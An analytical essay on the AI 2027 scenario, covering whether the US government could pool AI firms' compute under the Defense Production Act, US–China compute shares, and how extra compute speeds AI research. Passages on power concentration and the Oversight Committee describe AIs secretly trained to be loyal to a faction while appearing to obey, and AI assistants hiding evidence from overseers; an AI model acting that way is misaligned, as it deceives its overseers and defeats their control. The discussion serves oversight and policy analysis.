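H100e probably understates how well China can run AI models, as opposed to training them. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e because the chip is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models.

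Dean's production forecast hardly models Chinese manufacturing. It estimates future supply from the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, and assumes that the rest of the market will grow similarly. The 100 million total and China's share of it therefore don't account for any surge in Chinese production.

Dean allows for Chinese production when dividing up the stock, describing it as large but about three years behind Nvidia in quality. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that Huawei makes 2 million of its 910C chips in the year to mid-2026. ChinaTalk counts only 650,000 since early 2024. The difference in compute is smaller, because ChinaTalk credits each chip with almost twice as much compute as the scenario does, but on this evidence the scenario's estimate for Huawei is not too low. China would need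 about 22 percent of the world's compute for OpenBrain's pooled advantage to fall from fivefold to threefold.

### The same pool today

If, at the end of 2025, OpenAI had taken two thirds of its four American rivals' compute, as OpenBrain does in the story, its share of the world's running compute would have risen from 11 to 29 percent. That 2.7-fold increase is slightly larger than OpenBrain's 2.5-fold, but it would have left OpenAI far short of half the world's compute. Taking all of the rivals' compute would have brought it only to 38 percent.

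The comparison with China is also less favourable than in the story. A merged Chinese developer with three quarters of ChinaTalk's total would have had 2.1 million H100e, more than OpenAI's 1.74 million. Pooling would have given OpenAI 2.2x as much as the Chinese developer. Many of the chips that China rents abroad belong to companies the United States could pressure. Without any chips rented abroad, the Chinese developer would have had about 1.4 million H100e, and OpenAI's advantage would have been 1.3x before pooling and 3.4x after, compared with 2x and 5x in the story. These ratios slightly overstate China's relative position, because ChinaTalk counts chips delivered and Epoch AI counts chips in use.

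The shortfall is mostly on the American side. China's share is close to the scenario's forecast, but the leading American company had 11 percent of the world's compute in 2025, compared with the 20 percent forecast for OpenBrain.

Growth during 2026 has probably narrowed the difference. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute this year, the world's compute triples and the other three developers keep their shares, the same transfer in December would raise OpenAI's share from about 15 to 34 percent. Leaving out chips rented abroad, and assuming that China's compute also triples, OpenAI would have 1.7 times as much compute as the merged Chinese developer before pooling and 4 times as much after. China may struggle to grow that fast. To keep its 9 percent share of the world's compute, it would need about 9 percent of the new supply. Huawei's output and licensed Nvidia sales each make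 up less than that, so smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers would have to supply the rest.

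## Could the US government pool the companies' compute?

In *AI 2027*, the President uses only the Defense Production Act (DPA) to close five rival AGI projects and move most of their compute to OpenBrain in about a month. The companies' leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that this cooperation makes the plan politically and legally possible. If the chief executives resisted, they expect "a huge political and legal nightmare".

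### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, early in the Korean War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) describes it as a broad set of powers to influence domestic industry in the interest of national defence. Three of the Act's seven original titles are still in force.

Title I lets the President put a defence contract ahead of a company's other orders and require any company able to do the work to accept it. A contractor whose contract has a priority rating must pass the rating on to its suppliers. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes, OpenBrain has had a government contract with a DX rating, the higher of the two ratings, since early 2027 at the latest. OpenBrain could therefore place rated orders for compute with Amazon or Google, which would have to serve it before other customers. They would keep their chips,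 and could charge their normal prices because the rules let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't meet its usual terms.

The other Title I power is to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the President thinks necessary for national defence. The regulations let officials tell a company to reserve capacity, or to take or stop a particular action. This part of the Act comes closest to supporting a forced transfer of compute. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. AI chips would probably pass that test in the story. The government has rarely used allocation since the early Cold War, although the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country.

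Title I doesn't mention closing a research project, but the President could get much the same result by allocating nearly all of the project's compute to other uses. He couldn't use priority orders to move its researchers to OpenBrain, because the Act exempts employment contracts.

The closest precedent for forcing companies to supply another private company comes from California's energy crisis of 2001. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the Clinton and Bush administrations used the Act to keep electricity and gas shippers supplying the state's utilities. The suppliers were continuing a service they already sold, and they didn't have to close a business or hand its equipment to a competitor.

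Title III covers loans, purchases and other financial incentives. The government could use it to help pay for new datacentres, but not to force anyone to sell an existing one. Recent administrations have used it freely. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest money was going to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries.

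Title VII lets competitors make *voluntary agreements* with the government's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. If the companies are willing, Title VII is a better legal basis than Title I for sharing research and dividing up work, which antitrust law would otherwise make risky. The story's plan would probably need Title I for the compute and Title VII for much of the cooperation.

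### The steel mills and the price of a taking

In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do it.

At the time, Title II of the DPA let the government requisition property. Truman didn't rely on it, and his lawyers told the Court that its procedure for taking real property was too slow and cumbersome for the emergency. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953. A rival company could argue that a President who used "allocate" to hand over its datacentres would be reviving a seizure power that Congress chose to drop.

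Courts usually apply the test from Justice Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case, which says a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress opposes it. An order making Google serve OpenBrain first would have a fairly strong legal basis, much stronger than an order closing Google's AGI research and permanently transferring its chips. Courts have also recently wanted clear wording from Congress before accepting government powers of great economic importance.

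The Military Selective Service Act could provide a more direct route, because it still lets the President take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory orders. Those orders must be for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, so the government would have to argue that compute for OpenBrain qualifies.

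The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, which normally means market value. A company that objects can usually sue for the money afterwards but can't stop the taking. The clause would therefore make pooling expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

The cost of pooling compute depends on what the government does with each company. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines, and the Supreme Court decided in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing. The Army also took over a laundry in Omaha, and the Court decided in 1949 that the government had to pay for the customers the laundry lost as well as for the use of the plant. Under these precedents, the government might owe nothing for closing an AGI project but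 would owe a lot for using its datacentres.

Anthropic rents most of its compute, so it is unclear whether the government would owe it compensation. In 1923 the Court refused compensation to a buyer whose contract became worthless when the government requisitioned all of the supplier's steel. In 1931 it awarded compensation to a paper company that lost its right to draw water when the government requisitioned a power company's electricity. Anthropic would need to show that renting a datacentre is more like the right to water than the contract for steel.

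Anthropic's lease of SpaceX datacentres, at $1.25 billion a month, gives a rough market price for compute. Thirty percent of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025 was about seventeen times Colossus 1, the datacentre that Anthropic rents in full, so renting it at that price would have cost up to $21 billion a month, or about $255 billion a year. The world has six times as much compute by late 2027 in the scenario, though each unit would be cheaper. OpenBrain might still be able to pay, since *AI 2027* values it at $10 trillion by February 2028, and $255 billion would be about 2.5 percent of that. It could offer its rivals shares worth close to the market price of their compute, which would make their consent more believable than token payments do.

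### Is the Act in force?

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. Those provisions lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress didn't restore them until November (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defence bill then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to a 2026 update to the same report.

The DPA is very probably in force as of November 2026, but only until 11 December unless Congress extends it again. A draft by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) extended the DPA alongside other laws that would then expire on 11 December 2026. On 2 September the President signed a stopgap funding law, which extends various expiring authorities and runs to the same date, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. According to Congressional Research Service's *The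 DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a pending House bill would extend the DPA for five years beyond its September 2026 expiry date. Last winter's extension was part of the annual defence bill, but this year's defence bill has stalled in the Senate. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) forecasts that Congress will either assemble a large year-end package or pass more short extensions.

For the story to work, the Act has to be in force in November 2027. If it had lapsed, the President would lose the priority and allocation powers. A few sections never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements and the one protecting companies from damages when they break a contract to comply with the Act. A pool that every company joined willingly could therefore survive a lapse better than a compulsory one.

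### Would the companies agree?

In the story, the leaders of the trailing companies have reason to accept pooling because they want to preserve their power. If they refuse a seat at OpenBrain, they may have no part in the most important project in the world. They also trust OpenBrain's safety record much less than OpenBrain does, and joining gives them some say over safety there.

Real companies have been willing to discuss government involvement, though on very different terms from handing their compute to a competitor. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research internationally. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories didn't want a pause now but wanted the option of one later, with support from a third party. Transformer's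 *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that officials had discussed taking stakes in major AI companies and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving the government shares voluntarily.

Some of the companies are also bitter rivals. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, took OpenAI to trial in spring 2026 in a $134 billion lawsuit. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even when the Pentagon threatened its business. It is hard to imagine xAI or Anthropic giving up its compute to OpenAI for a nominal payment unless its leaders believed the alternative was much worse.

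At some companies, a few people could agree on the company's behalf. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, Google's founders together control most of Alphabet's, and SpaceX has reportedly told investors that only Musk can remove himself as chief executive. But other shareholders could sue if these leaders gave away valuable assets in exchange for personal positions at OpenBrain. The cloud companies that own the datacentres and the customers with contracts to use them wouldn't have agreed to the deal either. So the promise not to sue would have to cover far more people than five chief executives.

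### How far has real government control gone?

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to allow unrestricted military use of its AI. Anthropic had refused because it was concerned about fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Officials threatened to cancel its contract, designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer, told AP that the government had never used the Act to make companies produce something they considered unsafe, or to dictate their terms of service. The administration later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The dispute was about what the military could do with Anthropic's model, and nobody proposed taking its chips.

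Compute did come up a few months later, when the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials worried about the model's hacking abilities, but also that Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve both more customers and the government. The request had nearly the same effect as a priority order, but no law supported it. Anthropic could have refused, though that would have hurt its relationship with the administration. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

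Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, relaying a Washington Post report from November 2026, says that Pentagon leaders discussed using the Act to press Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that the Act can't be used to choose a company's chief executive. But an official said it could be used to force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which would be the most direct threat to the chip supply. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. Even if they did, it is unclear whether anyone conveyed the idea to Nvidia, whose board didn't see the discussions as a threat.

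Other steps have dealt with safety and oversight. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described White House discussions in May about reviewing powerful models before release, and in June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment doesn't by itself give the government any new claim on the companies' compute.

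None of these events is a precedent for pooling. They look more like what a 2024 report by the research group Convergence Analysis called "soft nationalization", in which the government gains influence over AI companies through many separate measures without owning them. *AI 2027* uses the same phrase for something much more drastic.

In a letter on strategic compute, though, OpenAI argues that American cyber defence depends on having both the strongest defensive models and enough secure compute to run them. A President who wanted to allocate compute under Title I could make much the same argument for treating it as a defence resource.

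### Could it happen in a month?

The government can issue orders quickly. On 27 March 2020, Trump ordered the use of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to get ventilators from General Motors, and the health department announced a contract twelve days later. General Motors had until the end of August to deliver all 30,000 ventilators. In the story, the datacentres already exist, so the government could get compute sooner than it got ventilators.

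Voluntary agreements take longer. In June 2026, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act's provision for them so that munitions makers could work together on supply problems. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reported that the effort had taken nine months to put together. In CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, the official in charge described the aim as getting companies' advice on "nasty issues" in the supply chain. This was a far smaller task than merging six AI companies, and the government wasn't treating it as a race it could lose by the end of the year.

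*AI 2027* also describes a merger in China. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes that when Chinese companies start working with DeepCent in mid-2026, they share only ideas at first, because they are busy finishing their existing work. By the end of the year, they begin sharing model weights and dividing tasks between their datacentres. The Chinese companies take about half a year to reach this point, under a government with far more power over companies than the US government has. OpenBrain gets a month, though it has much better AI to help with the software.

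Customers needn't delay the transfer for long, because the DPA shields a cloud company from damages if it drops them to obey an order. But they would lose services that hospitals, banks and government agencies may depend on, and somebody would have to decide which services to keep running. The political backlash could be severe, because in the story the public is already turning against AI.

Merging the staff may take longer than moving the work. OpenBrain's most secret group has 200 researchers and 50 government officials early in 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland assume several of them are spies. Bringing in much of the staff of five more companies would add people OpenBrain hasn't vetted, and full security clearances normally take months. Newcomers could work on less sensitive projects in the meantime, but then OpenBrain wouldn't get the full benefit of their expertise.

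Lawsuits could also matter within this timetable, although Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the courts too slow to stop OpenBrain and the White House. The Supreme Court decided the steel case 55 days after Truman's order. A district judge had ruled against Truman after three weeks, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills until the final ruling. At the same speed, a case over an order given in early November 2027 would end around New Year, and OpenBrain might have to return the chips before it finished Safer-2.

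A slower transfer would remove much of the pool's benefit when OpenBrain most needs it. If OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises steadily from 20 to 50 percent during November and then stays there, it averages about 25 percentage points above 20 percent over the three months to the end of January. If the rise takes all three months, the average is 15 points. OpenBrain would still reach 50 percent by February, but it would have had 40 percent less extra compute while rebuilding its capabilities.

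### One project or several?

In the story, the government pools compute to keep OpenBrain ahead of DeepCent. Closing the other American projects also stops them from building a dangerous model while OpenBrain slows down. OpenBrain spends about three months getting back to Agent-4's level, and its nearest American rival is only about three months behind. If that gap still held in October 2027, the rival could build its own version of Agent-4 at about the time OpenBrain finished Safer-2. OpenBrain's slowdown would then have delayed the dangerous model without preventing it. With one project, the government needs to persuade only one developer to be careful.

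In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a single project for nearly the opposite reason. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes this recommendation and examines a project under direct government control, suggesting the DPA as a possible legal basis. Concentrating compute would let a project take more care or race faster. In *AI 2027* it does both, since the President chooses to race in February 2028, three months after the pool begins.

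Pooling could improve security or weaken it. One project is easier to guard than six, and the government could give it the best protection available. But it would also be a more valuable target, with more insiders who could steal from it. Many of the weaknesses lie outside the AI companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American datacentres rely on Chinese-made components, many of which could be compromised. Those components would still be there if OpenBrain took charge of the datacentres.

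In a single project, one mistake can also affect everything. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that centralisation makes DeepCent more secure but also makes it a single point of failure, so it has to work more cautiously. OpenBrain would have the same problem after the merger. If its alignment method had a hidden flaw, no other leading American company would be working on a different method or testing OpenBrain's models against its own.

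The strongest objection is that one group would control the most powerful technology in the country. In the past, anyone trying to seize power needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Sufficiently capable AIs could replace them. In *AI 2027*, some of OpenBrain's leaders are already fantasising about taking over. They could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to them, and those AIs would appear to obey everyone else while spreading through the government and the economy. If the companies remained separate and competing, any such group would face others with comparable AI.

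Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought weighed these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but they couldn't tell whether it would make the race with China better or worse, or how it would affect security. They tentatively concluded that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They thought making either arrangement safer was more valuable than pushing for a single project.

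Some recent proposals try to get the safety benefit without a merger. In August 2026, the think tank IFP suggested that the government identify the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research and, if companies cross a set threshold, give them incentives to move compute and staff to safety work or useful applications. Each company would keep its own chips. IFP also wants to avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse, or putting careful companies at a disadvantage. According to Axios, the July 2026 plan that Larsen helped write has several companies in several countries advancing slowly under a verified agreement, and lists concentrated power among the dangers. The plan carries much less risk of concentrated power than the slowdown ending, but it requires the deal with China that the governments in the story fail to reach in December 2027.

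### The Oversight Committee

*AI 2027* tries to limit this danger through the Oversight Committee, whose powers come from an amendment to OpenBrain's government contract. After the merger, the whole committee must approve any change to the *Spec*, the document that sets out how OpenBrain's AIs should behave. The AIs put the committee's formal orders above those of any individual leader, and they must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Every member can also read records of everyone's conversations with the most powerful models, which is supposed to stop members from using the AIs to plot against each other.

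The committee faces its first real political test in March 2028. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but the members support different presidential candidates and can't consult it in secret. They argue about whether the sitting government should get its help, and eventually agree to give both major parties the same access. Some members agree on principle, while others worry about a leak or objections from Congress and the courts. The shared records help bring about this agreement, as do institutions outside the committee that the members still fear.

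The arrangement doesn't formally include those outside checks. Congress chooses none of the committee's members, and OpenBrain and the government could again amend the contract that sets its rules. About half the members are officials whom the President can normally dismiss. If approval by the whole committee means unanimity, a single executive can block a change to the Spec, but only while the others can't replace that executive.

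The records would also be too long for people to read. In February 2028, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 think at 75 times human speed, so they do 30 million person-days of thinking every day. Even if only a thousandth of that appeared in conversations with people, the members and their staff would need AI assistants to search the records. Those assistants would probably be Safer models too, so if the models had a secret loyalty built in, the assistants could hide the evidence.

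Readable reasoning offers better protection at first. If someone trained Safer-1 or Safer-2 to serve them secretly, the alignment team might find the plan in the model's thoughts. That protection weakens with Safer-3, whose thoughts people can no longer read directly.

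## How much research speed does extra compute buy?

If OpenBrain got its rivals' chips, it would use more of them for experiments than for anything else. An AI researcher can come up with a new training method in seconds, but it can rarely tell whether the method works without training a model, usually a small one, and measuring the result. Extra researchers produce more ideas to test but don't make the training runs finish any sooner.

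Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), the supplement behind the scenario's multipliers, describes a typical month at an AI company. Most of the compute goes to one big training run, and several teams share the rest. They debug their ideas in tiny runs, test the promising ones in small weekly runs, and scale up the best. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment, but once AIs write the code almost instantly, every team is waiting for chips.

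To estimate how much this wait matters, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that every researcher at OpenBrain works thirty times faster while the number of chips stays the same. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the usual compute for each hour of work they experience. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this cuts what a researcher achieves in that hour to 22 percent of normal, so research speeds up about sevenfold instead of thirtyfold. Having thirty times as many researchers triples the speed, and making them all as good as the company's best multiplies it by 2.5. The AIs would mostly be copies of one another with the same blind spots, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lower their estimate to 26x, which they round to 25x for an AI that matches the best human researchers.

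Beyond that point, more copies or faster thinking would bring sharply diminishing returns. A higher multiplier has to come mainly from choosing better experiments and learning more from each one, a skill researchers call *research taste*. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with better choice of experiments accounting for a factor of 3.25. Agent-4's 70x is 2.8 times the 25x level, so on this scale its taste exceeds the best human's by almost as much as the best human's exceeds the median researcher's.

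### Three comparisons

A simple rule combines the quality of a company's AI with the amount of compute it has:

speed = m × C^a

Here m is the research multiplier, C is compute and a is the *compute exponent*. If a is 1, doubling compute doubles research speed. If a is 0.5, doubling compute raises research speed by 41 percent, and if a is 0, it has no effect.

The rule counts compute separately from the multiplier, which fits how Kokotajlo and Lifland define every company's multiplier, relative to the compute OpenBrain would have on its normal growth trend. DeepCent's multiplier therefore describes what its AI could do with OpenBrain's chips, and having fewer chips slows DeepCent down further. *AI 2027* doesn't give an exponent, so the results below are arithmetic on its figures and not part of the forecast.

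| Compute exponent | Safer-1 after pooling | Pooled Safer-1 compared with a 70x rival that has a fifth of the compute | OpenBrain compared with DeepCent in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20x | 0.29 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 0.3 | 26x | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 29x | 0.54 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 32x | 0.64 | 3.0 |
| 0.65 | 36x | 0.81 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 50x | 1.43 | 6.7 |

Pooling gives OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute. At an exponent of 1, that raises Safer-1's research speedup from 20x to only 50x, short of Agent-4's 70x, so pooling alone doesn't cancel the capability penalty at that exponent or any lower one. Reaching 70x would take an exponent of about 1.37, meaning that doubling the compute would make research more than two and a half times as fast.

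OpenBrain doesn't need to match its own earlier speed if it can match DeepCent's. Suppose DeepCent had an AI as good as Agent-4 and a fifth of OpenBrain's pooled compute. Safer-1 would keep up if the exponent were at least about 0.78, or 0.60 if sabotage slowed DeepCent by 25 percent. This comparison favors DeepCent, which has nothing like Agent-4 in October 2027. If DeepCent has by then reached the point where OpenBrain was in August, with a multiplier of 25x, an exponent of 0.14 is enough. The required exponent rises to 0.57 once DeepCent reaches 50x.

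Both calculations also hold Safer-1 at its starting level, although it improves over time and Safer-2 is back at Agent-4's level by January. The pooled chips can't make up for the weaker model in November, but they make every later model more productive. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a 70x model on the pooled chips would do research at about 111 times the ordinary speed.

In February, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 200x to DeepCent's 150x, and five times the compute. With an exponent of 0.5 on compute, OpenBrain would move nearly three times as fast as DeepCent, even before counting the American cyberattacks. Oddly, *AI 2027* still has DeepCent too close behind in April for OpenBrain to wait.

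This is partly because the two companies were level in December, and a company that moves three times as fast as its rival for a month gains only two months of the rival's progress. OpenBrain may also be using many of its chips for safety. If 40 percent of its compute went to alignment training, it would have three times DeepCent's compute for everything else, and at the same exponent it would move 2.3 times as fast as DeepCent.

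The August 2027 figures suggest another explanation, that the scenario gives compute little weight when it compares the two companies. OpenBrain has a 25x multiplier to DeepCent's 10x, and twice the compute, yet it moves only about twice as fast. The multipliers alone would make it 2.5 times as fast, which leaves no room for any benefit from the extra chips. If the exponent on compute is near zero, OpenBrain would be only a third faster in February, and DeepCent would be close behind. But pooling would then have done little for OpenBrain's research, unless the chips helped mainly by letting it train Safer-3 sooner. *AI 2027* credits OpenBrain's recovery to compute, which is hard to reconcile with DeepCent staying so close.

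### When labour and compute can replace each other

A fixed exponent is a simplification, because the value of an extra chip depends on how much research labour there is to use it. Economists often describe such relationships with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is research speed, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight α sets how much compute counts relative to labour when the two are equal. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Some papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 when ρ is positive and below 1 when ρ is negative.

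The compute exponent follows from the formula:

a = αK^ρ / (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)

If ρ is 0, the exponent always equals α. If ρ is positive, labour and compute are substitutes, and the exponent falls towards 0 as labour grows, because enough clever researchers can do without more chips. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and the exponent rises towards 1 as labour grows. In that case, chips are most valuable to a company like OpenBrain, which has far more AI labour than it can supply with experiments.

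When labour and compute are complements, a fixed amount of compute also limits how fast research can go, however much labour a company adds. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this maximum relative to today's speed, assuming that α is 0.5 and that labour and compute start out equal. The last column below adds the compute exponent when research reaches 20x, Safer-1's speed.

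| ρ | Maximum speed with compute fixed | Compute exponent at 20x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2x | 20x is out of reach |
| −0.4 | 6x | 20x is out of reach |
| −0.2 | 32x | 0.91 |
| −0.15 | 102x | 0.78 |
| −0.1 | 1,024x | 0.67 |
| 0 | no maximum | 0.50 |

Pooling is most valuable in the rows where high multipliers are hardest to reach. On these assumptions, Safer-3 can reach 200x only if ρ is above about −0.13, which would put Safer-1's exponent between 0.5 and 0.74. OpenBrain could then keep pace with the 70x rival only if something else slowed the rival. The limit would be looser if research taste multiplied the value of every experiment instead of acting like extra labour.

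Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate involves the same trade-off. Their sevenfold gain from researchers who work thirty times faster corresponds to a compute exponent of about 0.45. If the exponent were 0.78, those researchers would make progress only about twice as fast, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's 25x estimate, which builds on this step, would fall to about 8x. Anyone who argues that the pool could let Safer-1 match a 70x rival also has to explain how a rival could reach 70x.

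### Is compute a hard bottleneck?

The value of ρ also matters to a dispute about whether AIs could improve AI very quickly without any new chips. Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute would stop an acceleration driven by software alone before AI became even ten times more efficient. It found no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked at other industries. Its example, as quoted by Forethought, was a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum research speed of 6x.

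Forethought accepts that this is one of the strongest objections to a rapid acceleration, but gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply research labour thousands of times over. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster at thinking. Bottlenecks tend to be weaker in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a research programme within days.

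Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a given model, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, so they need more compute as models grow. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world's chips can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down.

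Forethought also finds a low maximum speed implausible, because it thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely speed up today's research more than tenfold by designing better experiments, stopping hopeless ones early and learning more from small ones. Its best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite the bottleneck, AIs could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year on existing hardware.

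In *AI 2027*, the choice of ρ within this range matters before research labour has grown about 100,000-fold, which is when Forethought thinks it starts to make much difference. Agent-4's 300,000 copies, each thinking fifty times faster than a person, do the work of 15 million people. If OpenBrain had 1,000 human researchers before, its labour has grown 15,000-fold. Under Forethought's assumptions, research would then go 16 times faster with a ρ of −0.2, 40 times faster with −0.1, and 122 times faster with 0. The lowest of these is below Safer-1's multiplier, and the highest is well above Agent-4's.

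### What researchers have measured

Kokotajlo and Lifland based their estimate on two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times the compute would make people's research 1.2 to 2 times as fast, probably near the top of that range. This implies an exponent between 0.08 and 0.30. Six AI safety researchers polled on Slack gave a median speedup of 1.18 times for the same increase, an exponent of 0.07. With a tenth of their current compute, they expected to work at 60 percent of their current speed, an exponent of 0.22. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60 percent to 40 because they assumed that researchers at the leading companies depend more on compute, which gives an exponent of 0.40.

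The Slack answers fit the idea that labour and compute are complements, since losing compute slows research more than gaining it speeds research up. They also describe human researchers, who spend much of their time writing code while their chips do something less urgent. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to change once AIs do the coding. They estimate that giving a company's most valuable project all the chips instead of a fifth of them would then make it about five times as fast, compared with perhaps 1.5 times today. That project's exponent would rise from 0.25 to 1. The whole company would gain less, because it would have to take the chips from other projects or use new ones on less promising ideas.

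In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the supplement with a new model (AI Futures, 2025). It predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point. The new model combines coding labour and experiment compute in a CES function with a ρ of about −0.16, then multiplies the result by research taste. It also raises compute to the power 0.65 to account for diminishing returns, so the compute exponent can't exceed 0.65 at this setting, even with unlimited coding labour. At 0.65, the pooled Safer-1 would keep pace with a 70x rival only if the rival lost about a fifth of its speed to sabotage or other problems.

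Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what AI companies do. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that wants to keep costs down should respond by using much more compute per researcher if the two are good substitutes, but should hardly change the ratio if they are complements.

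The result depends on how they measure compute. When they use total research compute, the elasticity is 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily, and the compute exponent would shrink towards 0 as AI labour grew. Bigger models may need bigger experiments, so they also measure compute as the number of experiments of nearly the largest size that a company could run. The estimate is then −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and one near zero would put the compute exponent close to 1.

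The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance in the calculation with large experiments, and they warn that it could make that estimate badly wrong. They also inferred many wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and their staff counts don't separate researchers from salespeople. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a LessWrong post, cites the conflicting estimates as a reason to look beyond the CES formula.

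The one-to-three ratio of research to training compute that Whitfill and Wu used is also in doubt. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions, because Epoch AI counts any training that didn't go directly into a released model as an experiment.

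Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite that Epoch AI estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September review of the evidence. They list the effect of experiment compute on algorithmic progress (the compute exponent) among the quantities that researchers still need to estimate. They ask AI companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments in each area of research, and they found no public data on how much companies use to run AIs that do research.

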